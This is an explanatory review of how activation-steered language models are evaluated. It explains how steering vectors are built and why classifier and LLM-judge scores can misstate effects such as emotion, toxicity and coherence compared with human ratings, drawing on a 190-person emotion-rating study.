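# Evaluating steered language models: what classifiers miss and what human ratings add

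## Steering, automated scorers and human ratings

Steering is a family of methods for changing a large language model's behaviour while it generates text, without retraining it. In the most common form, researchers add a vector to the numbers the model computes internally at each step, which shifts the output towards a chosen property, called the target attribute, such as joy, toxicity or a Shakespearean style. Any other change is a side effect. For example, the text may lose coherence, take on a second emotion or wander off topic. Most published work on steering uses software to check for both the target attribute and side effects.

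### How a steering vector works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Braun (2025) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each an ID number. The model looks up a vector for each ID, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. The vectors passed from layer to layer are the model's activations. A last step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

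Steering relies on the observation that many concepts roughly correspond to directions in these activations. An early example came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun considers it well supported that some concepts have their own independent directions, at least approximately. Hesees the stronger claim, that nearly every concept has one, as almost certainly false for current models. When two directions overlap, steering along one also moves the text along the other. Braun cites work in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Some side effects therefore probably come from how the model represents concepts, and more careful engineering won't necessarily remove them.

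Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, gave a simple recipe for building a steering vector from texts in a given style, which they called a style vector. For joy, they took Reddit comments with the label "joy" and contrast comments with other emotion labels. They ran both groups through the model, recorded the activations at a given layer, averaged each group and subtracted:

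$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{target}} - \bar{a}_{\text{contrast}}$$

While the model writes its answer, the software adds a multiple of that vector to the activation at the same layer:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} + \lambda v$$

The number λ is the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers each. If joyful texts average (3, 1) and contrast texts average (1, 2), then v is (2, −1), and with λ = 0.5 an activation of (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5). Konen and colleagues steered Alpaca-7B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers each, by adding λv at three of the 33 layers.

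Most later methods are related to this one. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the mean difference as the dominant way to build a steering vector. Contrastive activation addition, a well-known variant, averages the differences within matched pairs of examples, which gives the same result as subtracting one mean from the other.

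A λ of zero means no steering, and a negative λ steers the model away from the target. Values of λ can't be compared directly between studies, because the effect also depends on the model, the style and how many layers receive the vector. If λ is too large, the text becomes incoherent. When steered towards sadness at λ = 1, Alpaca described a fictional character as "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly sadly" and so on.

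Steering can also fail at ordinary strengths. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered a Llama 2 model on 36 multiple-choice datasets and measured how far its preference moved towards the intended answer. On average it moved towards that answer, but it moved away in about a third of the samples, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Researchers therefore can't assume that steering has changed a given text as planned.

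Studies usually compare steering with two older methods, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means asking for the property in words ("Write the answer in an angry manner") without changing the model's internals. Fine-tuning means training the model further on suitable examples, which permanently changes its weights. LoRA, a variant of fine-tuning that needs less compute, trains a small set of added weights instead. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a benchmark of 23 methods, includes all of these as baselines.

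### One prompt and its scores

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate emotion-steered texts. One prompt asked for a typical day for a family in the 1980s. The unsteered model wrote a cheerful, rather generic scene with bacon and toast, spaghetti and meatballs, a sitcom and bedtime. Steered towards anger at λ = 0.2, it wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford others. The mother does the laundry by hand because the family has no washing machine, and the father comes home worn out by his boss and drinks beer in front of the television.

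Nobody in the second text is exactly angry, though a reader might find anger at an unfair life in it, or mostly sadness. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said rather than what is said, but here the content has changed too, since the family has become poor. How much of this each scorer can detect depends on its input and the form of its output.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled text. It gives an answer a score for each of a fixed set of labels. This study uses a version of the small language model DistilRoBERTa, which returns a probability for each emotion, with the probabilities adding up to one. The researchers track the probability of the target emotion, here anger.

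An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with a rubric and the answer to be scored, often along with the original request. It returns whatever the rubric specifies. Diallo and colleagues had the model that wrote the texts also rate their comprehensibility from 1 (clear and logical) to 10 (nonsensical, with "an angry cup of coffee" as the example). Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 1 to 5 how far an answer showed the target attribute. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the judge was given the request, the response and a set of lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each letter instead of having it write an answer.

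A human rating is a score that a person gives on a stated scale. Participants in the emotion study read the 1980s text and rated it on seven scales from 0 to 7, one for each of six emotions and one for comprehensibility. Their instructions were to rate the emotion the text conveyed, regardless of what they felt themselves. Ten people rated each text. A reader can rate both anger and sadness high, whereas the classifier's scores must add up to one across its labels.

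### Why software does most of the scoring

The 2024 style-vector paper shows why classifiers became the default way to score steered text. Konen and colleagues wrote 50 factual prompts ("Who painted the Mona Lisa?") and 49 subjective ones ("Describe a piece of artwork"), and generated answers over a range of steering strengths (λ). They scored sentiment with VADER, a rule-based analyser, and emotions with a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. Scores for the target emotions rose clearly with λ on the subjective prompts but barely changed on the factual ones, which they counted as a good sign. When they added an instruction to the prompt instead of steering the model, sentiment barely shifted, though emotion changed much more.

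To draw curves like these, researchers need a score for every combination of prompt, strength and style, and a new set of scores whenever they change the method. A classifier produces these scores cheaply and always gives the same text the same score, so another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Human ratings quickly become expensive. Deshpande and colleagues compared 320 combinations of concept, method, model and strength on 100 prompts each, or 32,000 answers, just to study design choices. Diallo and colleagues paid each participant £7.50 to rate 48 texts. At that rate, ten readers for each of the 32,000 answers would cost £50,000 before any platform fees.

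Konen and colleagues also printed some of the answers, which changed in ways that a sentiment or emotion score can't record. They had built their "positive" vector from restaurant reviews, and when they used it on a prompt about family life in 1980, the model wrote about a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner. VADER can score the positive tone of this answer but not its focus on food. When they steered the model in the negative direction and asked for a holiday anecdote, it invented a story of racist abuse and a physical attack, so the events changed as well as the tone. Konen and colleagues wrote that the classifiers "are not perfect", that the results showed only a general tendency, and that they planned to study how people perceive the texts. The 2026 emotion study, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, is that follow-up.

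LLM judges have since taken over much of this work, especially for long answers. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, attribute this to the models' growing capability and the cost of human annotation. Flexibility is probably just as important. A judge needs only a description of the target attribute, while a classifier needs labelled examples, and good datasets exist for a limited number of attributes. According to Deshpande and colleagues, the judge usually scores steering success and coherence. The benchmark AxBench also scores whether the answer still follows the instruction.

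Jafari and colleagues also note that steering studies typically rely on a single frontier model as judge. Sometimes that model belongs to the same family that supplied the training or test data, and it may then favour text typical of that family. Deshpande and colleagues compared their judge with the larger Claude Opus and found that the scores correlated well. This is a reasonable argument for using the cheaper model, but it doesn't show whether either model's scores match human ratings.

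### Measuring agreement

Several statistics describe how closely two sets of scores agree, and they can give quite different impressions of the same data.

Pearson correlation (r) measures how close the relation between two sets of scores comes to a straight line. To compute it for n texts, researchers first restate each score as its distance from the average of its own set, counted in standard deviations (the standard deviation being a measure of how widely a set of scores spreads). If $z_i$ is the restated automated score of text i and $w_i$ its restated human rating, r is the average of their products:

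$$r = \frac{z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_n w_n}{n}$$

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. For Haiku's and Opus's scores, it ranged from .72 to .88. Squaring the lower value gives .52, so a straight-line prediction from one judge's scores accounts for about half of the variation in the other's. The correlation can be high even when the scores differ. If a judge gave every text exactly two points more than people did, r would still be 1. A curved relation lowers r. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, includes an example in which two measures always rise together but r is only .78.

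Spearman correlation avoids the problem with curves by comparing ranks instead of the numbers themselves, as the statistics guide *Statistics decrypted* explains. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), people and an LLM judge ranked five steering methods in the same order, so the Spearman correlation over the five averages is 1, even though the second-place method averaged 0.50 from one and 0.66 from the other.

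Cohen's kappa (κ) applies when two scorers sort texts into categories, such as "refused" and "complied". It corrects for the agreement that would come about by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

The judge in *Genesis Steering* agreed with a harmfulness classifier on 94.9% of 45,200 responses. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the judge marked only 10.0% of the responses as compliance and the classifier marked only 11.5% as harmful. Two scorers who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree about 81% of the time (0.100 × 0.115 + 0.900 × 0.885). The reported κ is .74, which means the two achieved roughly three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. McHugh's guide to rater agreement for health researchers describes a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples with almost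 the same raw agreement, 94.2%, but a κ of only .555. McHugh would place little confidence in results with a κ below .60.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different people agree when they rate the same texts on a scale. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from error. They call values below .5 poor, .5 to .75 moderate, .75 to .9 good and above .9 excellent. They add that a value can also be low because the items differ little from one another.

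The ICC can be calculated for one rater or for the mean of k raters, and the two values can differ greatly. For texts steered towards anger, Diallo and colleagues report .33 for one rater and .79 for the mean of ten. With a value of .33, two thirds of the variance in a single person's ratings is error. Averaging ten people divides that error variance by ten if their errors are independent, which gives .33 / (.33 + .067), or about .83. (The published figure averages over 19 prompts, so it needn't match exactly.) The .79 means that the average of ten readers is a good measurement, even though any two of them may disagree.

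Averaging also makes automated scorers appear to agree more closely with people, because it cancels errors that pull in opposite directions. The correlation of .985 for disgust in the emotion study rests on eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. Agreement on single texts can be much lower. Both kinds of figure cover only the attributes that researchers chose to score. Anyone who plans to put a steered model in front of readers also needs to know whether a higher score means that those readers notice the intended change and little else.

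## Why a classifier score can mislead after steering

Suppose a team steers a model towards anger, and its classifier then labels more of the answers "angry". More of the answers may really be angry, or the classifier may be making more mistakes on steered text than on ordinary text. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the error for any assumed mistake rates, but there is limited evidence on whether steering actually changes a classifier's mistakes.

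### When steering changes the error rates

The simplest case is a scorer that answers yes or no, with people's judgement counting as the truth. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of angry texts that it labels angry. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other texts that it labels angry by mistake. If π is the true share of angry texts, then

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)$$

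Solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

If a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and steering raises the true share of angry texts from 20% to 60%, the classifier labels 24% of texts as angry before steering and 52% after. The measured gain is 28 points instead of 40. Lee and colleagues show that, in general, an imperfect scorer overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the classifier overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it.

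Now suppose steering also raises the FPR to 0.3, say by scattering angry words through texts that aren't angry. The same 52% score would mean that only 44% of the texts are angry. Even if the true share had stayed at 20%, the classifier would report 40%, which could look like a sizable effect. The score can also understate the effect. Steered answers may express anger in ways the classifier hasn't learned. If that lowers the TPR to 0.6 while the FPR stays at 0.1, a score of 52% means that 84% of the texts are angry.

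Steering does seem to make models use more keywords related to the target concept. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports word counts for Qwen3-8B, steered towards one concept in each of various opposed pairs. For each pair, the researchers picked the 20 words that most distinguished stories about the target from stories about its opposite. These words made up 1.87% of unsteered responses, and 2.26%, 2.83% and 3.99% at three increasing strengths. The mean steering scores at those strengths were 1.19, 1.33 and 1.35. Between the last two strengths, use of the words grew by about two fifths while the score rose by only 0.02. The extra keywords apparently had little effect on this scorer, but they might have more effect on one that relies more heavily on vocabulary.

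Theory also suggests that stronger steering will produce more keywords. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which a concept is just a set of tokens. As steering strength rises, most of the target concept's tokens become more likely and then less likely, while the few most characteristic tokens keep becoming more likely. At very high strengths, those few have nearly all the probability. The "sadly sadly sadly" answer from the 2024 style-vector paper looks like an example. It has plenty of sad vocabulary, but few readers would call it a good expression of sadness.

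Some researchers already guard against this. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which deals with steering towards particular words, includes an instruction in the judge's prompt not to reward a text "merely for mentioning the target word once". This is a sensible precaution, but to measure how often the judge is still wrong, people would have to label samples of both unsteered and steered text, so that researchers could calculate the TPR and FPR separately for each.

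Without such labels, a team that corrects its steered scores with error rates from ordinary text is assuming that the judge's error rates are the same on steered text. Lee and colleagues state that their correction still works when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. They consider this plausible because researchers normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. A steering study may well do so too, but steering deliberately changes the text the judge reads, so the error rates may also change.

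### Why most flags can be false

The meaning of a positive label, or flag, changes even when the error rates stay fixed. Take a toxicity classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.02, and run it on 10,000 texts:

| Truly toxic | Correct flags | False flags | Correct share of flags | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 160 | 91% | 17.6% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% | 2.8% |

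The base rate is the true share of toxic texts. When it drops below about 2.4%, most flags are false, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Successful steering away from toxicity can by itself lower the base rate that far. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that the high-scoring texts after strong detoxification were mostly false positives, though a falling base rate may not be the only cause.

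The observed rate also has a floor: with an FPR of 0.02, no steering method can push it below 2%, apart from chance variation. In the table, true toxicity falls by a factor of 20, but the observed rate falls by a factor of only about six. A second method that halved the toxic share again, to 0.5%, would lower the observed rate only from 2.8% to 2.4%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives error rates for a real judge, which decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. Its TPR was 87.1% and its FPR was 3.2%. By the formula above, when the observed rate from this judge is 20%, the true rate is almost exactly 20%, but when the observed rate is 5%, the true rate is only about 2%. Researchers who steer a model away from something rare are usually measuring low rates, where even a fairly accurate scorer can be off by a factor of two.

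An observed rate of zero isn't necessarily reassuring either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that carry out transactions, and that flagged nothing in one batch. The formula doesn't help there, because if the judge misses nearly every case of some failure, an observed rate of zero is compatible with almost any true rate. Only human labels can narrow the range.

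### Labels that share one probability

Because an emotion classifier's probabilities add up to one, a rise in one emotion can hide a rise in another. Suppose steering turns a mildly sad text into one that is very sad but even more angry than sad. The anger score might rise from 0.05 to 0.55 while the sadness score falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so the text appears to have become less sad.

Two labels can still rise together if a third label, such as "neutral", loses probability. In the emotion study by Diallo and colleagues, steering towards anger raised the classifier's scores for both anger and disgust. But at most one label can exceed 0.5, and as the target's score approaches 1, every other label's score must approach zero.

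In the same study, the classifier's scores for non-target emotions mostly stayed flat or fell as the steering strength rose, while readers often saw related emotions grow. Diallo and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier is highly selective. But the scores must sum to one, which would produce at least part of this pattern regardless of what the classifier detected in the text.

Some studies discard even more information. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) steered two models towards six emotions and kept only the highest-scoring of seven labels for each generated sentence. A sentence that scored 0.45 for anger and 0.40 for sadness would count only as angry.

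A classifier with a separate output for each attribute avoids the constraint. Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, scores insults, threats and profanity separately in this way. Its scores can still mislead, though, because they express confidence rather than intensity. Welbl and colleagues point out that a text with a score of 0.7 isn't more severely toxic than one with 0.5, and that the higher score only means the classifier is more certain the text is toxic.

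The same applies to emotions. A good classifier should give anger a high probability for "I'm a little annoyed with you", which is mild but unmistakable, yet it may give a low one for an icily polite resignation letter that expresses fury. When steering raises the anger score from 0.6 to 0.95, the anger may have become more obvious without becoming stronger. The two probably tend to go together, since strong emotion is often easier to recognise. The probability may therefore be a usable stand-in for intensity in the middle of the range, but near 1 it can hardly rise further even if the emotion gets stronger.

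Even reading a score as confidence requires calibration, which means that about 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, which no real collection resembles. If a score of 0.7 correctly indicates a 70% chance of toxicity in an evenly split collection, then by Bayes' rule the same score indicates a 37% chance where 20% of texts are toxic, and about 2% where 1% are. Steering that makes toxicity rarer therefore also lowers the chance that a text with a score of 0.7 is toxic.

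### Text unlike the training data

A classifier's published error rate usually comes from test data that resembles its training data, and steered text may resemble neither. Welbl and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers such as Perspective were trained on forum and discussion comments, so any language model's output lies outside their intended use. For example, earlier studies cut each generated text off after 20 tokens, which sometimes left a fragment such as "ass" at the end and triggered the classifier.

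Steering can leave a consistent trace in a text even when an automated quality score looks fine. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with different random vectors, which had no intended meaning. They chose the steering settings with the help of a quality classifier to avoid degrading the text. They then fed the resulting texts back through the model and trained a small neural network on the activations to identify which copy had written each text. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are right, was 99.1% on whole texts.

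The experiment gives reason to doubt that steered text is just normal text with more of the target attribute. It doesn't show that such traces mislead ordinary classifiers, because the detector had access to the model's activations and its only task was to find the trace. An emotion classifier that sees only words might well be unaffected.

### When the same scorer selects and grades

Researchers may use the same classifier to label the texts from which they build the steering vector, to help choose the layer and strength, and to measure the result. Any bias in the classifier can enter at each stage, and the final score won't reveal it.

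Choosing a steering setting by its classifier score makes this problem worse. Suppose a team uses the earlier anger classifier, with its TPR of 0.8, to compare two settings. Setting A makes 60% of the texts angry and keeps the FPR at 0.1, so the classifier labels 52% of them angry. Setting B makes only 50% angry but adds more keywords and raises the FPR to 0.3, so the classifier labels 55% angry. The team picks B and reports a higher success rate for a worse setting. The more settings a team tries, the more chances it has to find one with an inflated score.

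This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this happened to Perspective. In a review of 241 papers, they describe researchers using it to filter training data, to label examples for classifiers and methods of controlling generation, and then to grade the resulting models. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would do well on such a test because the test contained the same errors.

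Their argument describes the loop persuasively, but they acknowledge that it rests on qualitative evidence. A direct test would optimise against a scorer more strongly at each step and ask people whether the text was still improving. Welbl and colleagues came somewhat closer to this, since they compared several strengths of detoxification and collected human ratings. To avoid circularity, they filtered the model's output with a separate classifier, but they filtered the training data with Perspective itself because it best matched the metric they would report. Once toxicity scores were close to zero, they considered it unclear whether further reductions would mean anything to readers, which is a much weaker finding than that optimising against a scorer makes steered text worse.

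Circularity doesn't always distort results much. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to score personality traits, both to choose which layer to steer and to measure how well steering worked. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, with an average trait score of 71 out of 100 at the best layer and between 50 and 57 at the other four. Three experts then rated 200 responses without knowing the steering strength or the judge's scores. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at about .91, so the judge's scores were probably not far off. A check like this takes little work compared with the rest of the study, and it addresses the problem more directly than adding a second LLM judge, which might share the first one's biases.

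### When a biased scorer still ranks methods correctly

A biased scorer can rank methods correctly, even if every number is off, when its error rates are the same for all of them. That ranking may be all most studies need. With equal error rates, the observed rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR)·π, which rises with π as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. The gaps between methods shrink, by a factor of 0.7 in the first example, but with enough texts the order comes out right.

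If the error rates differ, the order depends on the size of the true gap. Suppose methods A and B have the same TPR, but B's FPR is higher by d. Then

$$\text{observed}_A - \text{observed}_B = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}_A)(\pi_A - \pi_B) - d\,(1-\pi_B)$$

A scores higher than B on the classifier only if A's true lead, after shrinking, exceeds the points B gains from extra false positives. In the example with two settings, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, while B gains 10 points from extra false positives and so scores 3 points higher. If A's true lead had been 20 points, A would still have scored higher.

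Classifier errors often leave rankings unchanged. Welbl and colleagues found that methods with lower average classifier toxicity also tended to get lower average toxicity ratings from people. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for items that aren't in the catalogue, the judge's error rate ranged from about 2% for one catalogue to 22% for another. Correcting for these errors changed the estimated levels but not the order of the catalogues.

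*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which an LLM judge ranked two models in the wrong order. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on test questions with known answers, so their true accuracy was available. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The difference between its true positive rate and false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Applying one shared set of error rates to both models put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points. In maths, the judge treated the two models more evenly, but it still reported a gap of 4.6 points when the true gap was 0.3.

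Fiedler compared ordinary models on right and wrong answers, so the numbers don't carry over to steering, though the condition does. A ranking is fairly safe when the true differences are large and the methods produce similar kinds of text, for example one method at two neighbouring strengths. It is less safe when one method scatters keywords and another rewrites the whole answer, or when a paper compares steering with prompting and the results are close. A ranking can also change with the version of the scorer. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without notice, and rescoring the same material changed the order of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark.

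### What one score leaves out

Even a perfect ranking only orders the methods by the attribute that the scorer measures. A single score for that attribute can leave out:

- How intense it is, as opposed to how clearly it is present.
- Other attributes that grow along with it, such as sadness in a text steered towards anger.
- Whether the answer is still relevant. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, the judge for concept expression receives the concept and the generated text but not the user's request, so it has no way to notice that an answer has wandered off topic.
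- Coherence and naturalness. The same judge's instructions are to disregard grammar, logical coherence and fluency. This makes sense in a benchmark that scores several properties separately, but the concept score means much less when someone quotes it alone.
- Differences between readers. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the same toxic comment can drive some people away and draw others in, depending on their relationship to it. One number per text hides this, and scoring more properties of the text won't bring it back.
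- Effects on users over time. Jigsaw defined toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, yet its classifier only ever sees a short piece of text. When researchers removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, in an experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, those people spent less time there, which is hard to square with the definition. A classifier score for one steered reply says equally little about how a user will feel about the model after a month of conversations.

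## Emotion steering rated by 190 people and by a classifier

The emotion study by Diallo and colleagues illustrates some of these problems, because 190 people and a classifier scored the same steered texts. For five of the six emotions, people saw more of the target emotion as steering strengthened, and for most of these the classifier's average score also rose. Diallo and colleagues conclude that automatic scores can substitute for human ratings. Their data support this for broad trends in some emotions, but they report no agreement figures for single texts, and the classifier missed most of the trend for anger.

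### How the comparison worked

Diallo and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, a variant of Meta's Llama 3 that they chose because it responded best in preliminary tests. They built the steering vectors from GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. They could clearly assign 53,994 of these to one of six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise) or to "neutral". Joy had 19,440 comments, while fear had only 814. The software added the vectors at every layer, whereas the earlier study by Konen and colleagues used three layers.

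The 19 prompts ranged from "Come up with a fairy tale" to a request for an opinion on the role of government. For each prompt, the model wrote one unsteered text and one steered text for each combination of six emotions and seven strengths, from 0.05 to 0.35. That made 43 texts per prompt, or 817 in total. The researchers stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering had often badly damaged the text in preliminary tests. Each participant rated all the texts for one prompt and saw the unsteered text six times, once for each target emotion, which made 48 ratings on each of the seven scales.

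The researchers recruited 227 people through the platform Prolific and excluded 37 who failed a screening test or finished suspiciously fast. To pass the test, participants had to identify the main emotion in at least three of five personal accounts of emotional experiences from the ISEAR dataset. This was sensible, but it probably also made the panel better at recognising emotions than ordinary readers, and perhaps more likely to agree. None of the five accounts was about surprise, so the test couldn't check whether people recognised it. All the participants spoke English as their first language, and about 70% had a university degree. They took between 14 and 156 minutes, with an average of 65. Anyone who finished in 14 minutes spent less than 18 seconds per text, so some of the ratings may have been hasty.

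The classifier's model card, Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, reports 66% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each label. Random guessing among the seven labels (the six emotions and "neutral") would give 14%. The classifier was trained on tweets, Reddit comments, students' accounts of their own experiences and television dialogue, while the steered texts include fairy tales, letters and film scenes.

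The model card also lists GoEmotions and ISEAR among the classifier's six training datasets. GoEmotions also supplied the data for the steering vectors, and ISEAR supplied the screening texts. If the anger labels in GoEmotions are unusual, the vector may push the text towards that unusual version of anger, and the classifier may then score it higher. The screening favoured readers who agreed with ISEAR's labels. Both overlaps could make the classifier and the panel agree more than they would with independent data, though the study has no comparison to show by how much.

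The Llama model scored the comprehensibility of its own texts using a prompt that defined the scale. The human participants received no definition, and Diallo and colleagues suspect that some of them judged grammar and fluency while others gave lower scores to texts with difficult content.

### What readers perceived

The table gives the average human rating of the target emotion, on a 0 to 7 scale, without steering and at the highest steering strength. It also gives the reliability (ICC) of one person's ratings and of the mean of ten people's ratings.

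| Target emotion | λ = 0 | λ = 0.35 | ICC, one rater | ICC, ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | .33 | .79 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | .43 | .87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | .36 | .81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | .42 | .85 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | .24 | .71 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | .05 | .28 |

Average ratings for anger, joy and sadness peaked at λ = 0.30, at 3.36, 4.63 and 3.68, then declined with stronger steering. Joy fell by 0.8 points, so readers found the most strongly steered texts less joyful than those at λ = 0.20.

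Readers rated six copies of each unsteered text, so any differences between the copies' ratings come from the readers. Average joy for the copies ranged from 2.39 to 2.57 and average sadness from 1.12 to 1.35, so a difference of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely to come from inconsistent ratings alone. It could still come from chance differences in what the model wrote, because it wrote only one text for each prompt, emotion and strength. This may be why average anger fell from 1.97 at λ = 0.10 to 1.63 at 0.15 and then rose to 2.34 at 0.20.

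Steering towards surprise didn't work. A lack of data probably isn't the reason, since the surprise vector came from 5,839 comments and the much more effective fear vector came from 814. Steering towards surprise does seem possible with other vectors. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (Yong, Chang and colleagues, 2026) built its vectors from pairs of neutral and emotional answers to the same scenario. When Qwen2.5-7B was steered towards surprise, the average score from the paper's LLM judge rose from 72 to 89 out of 100.

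The abstract of the emotion study describes inter-rater reliability as high, with values of .71 to .87 for the mean of ten raters, excluding the emotion surprise. The researchers calculated each ICC from the eight texts for one prompt and one target emotion. These texts range from unsteered to strongly steered, so much of the real variation between them comes from the steering strength, λ. Ten readers can reliably tell weak steering from strong steering, but they might agree less about texts steered at the same strength.

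Comprehensibility started at about 5.8 or 5.9 and barely changed up to λ = 0.15. At 0.35, it fell to 4.10 for anger, 4.11 for fear and 2.77 for disgust, while texts steered towards joy and sadness became only slightly harder to understand. Over the last two steps, from 0.25 to 0.35, the comprehensibility of texts steered towards disgust fell by 1.89 points, while perceived disgust rose by only 0.32.

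Diallo and colleagues recommend moderate steering, at a λ of about 0.15, and write that it can "reliably amplify target emotions" while the text stays comprehensible. Average scores for the target emotions do rise at that strength, but the target emotion often doesn't stand out. Texts steered towards anger scored 1.63 for both anger and joy, and texts steered towards disgust scored lower for disgust (1.98) than for sadness (2.17). Disgust was clearly the strongest emotion at λ = 0.20, with 3.21 against 2.32 for anger, but comprehensibility had dropped from 5.70 to 4.97. Anyone who needs readers to recognise the intended emotion may have to accept less comprehensible text.

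### Where the classifier and the readers disagreed

Anger produced the largest disagreement. These are the average human ratings of texts steered towards anger:

| Emotion that people rated | λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.70 | 1.09 | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| Sadness | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 1.73 |
| Fear | 0.98 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
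| Joy | 2.43 | 1.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Disgust increased almost as much as anger, and sadness and fear increased somewhat. The classifier's anger score for the same texts rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 and peaked at λ = 0.20. Its disgust score rose from 0.2 to slightly over 0.5, because it classified much of the steered anger as disgust.

A team that used only the classifier would probably have decided that steering towards anger hardly works, and might have chosen λ = 0.20 as the best setting. Readers rated texts at that setting 2.34 for anger on average, compared with 3.36 at λ = 0.30, where comprehensibility was still 5.00. Studies that record only the most probable label, such as *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, might find even less anger.

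The classifier's emotion scores must sum to one, and those for non-target emotions mostly stayed flat or fell, but readers noticed many more side effects. Steering towards disgust raised perceived anger from 1.00 to 3.09 at λ = 0.30, and steering towards fear raised perceived sadness from 1.18 to 2.28.

Diallo and colleagues attribute these overlaps to readers, who tend to see related negative emotions together. This is plausible, but the texts may also contain several emotions. The paper prints two steered versions of the 1980s family, one for anger and one for sadness. They share several details, such as the children wearing the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, so a reader who finds sadness in the anger version isn't necessarily confusing the two emotions.

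Overlap between the steering vectors could produce such texts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, prompted a small Llama 3.2 model to express the same six emotions and compared its activations. From the middle layers onwards, anger lay close to disgust and sadness lay close to fear, while happiness and surprise were more isolated. The same two pairs are among the clearest overlaps in the human ratings. If the emotion study's model has a similar structure, which nobody has checked, an anger vector would also push the text towards disgust. Researchers could test this explanation against the one about human perception by showing the panel texts whose human authors intended only one emotion. Readers perceive disgust either way, so the distinction makes no practical difference to someone deploying the steered model.

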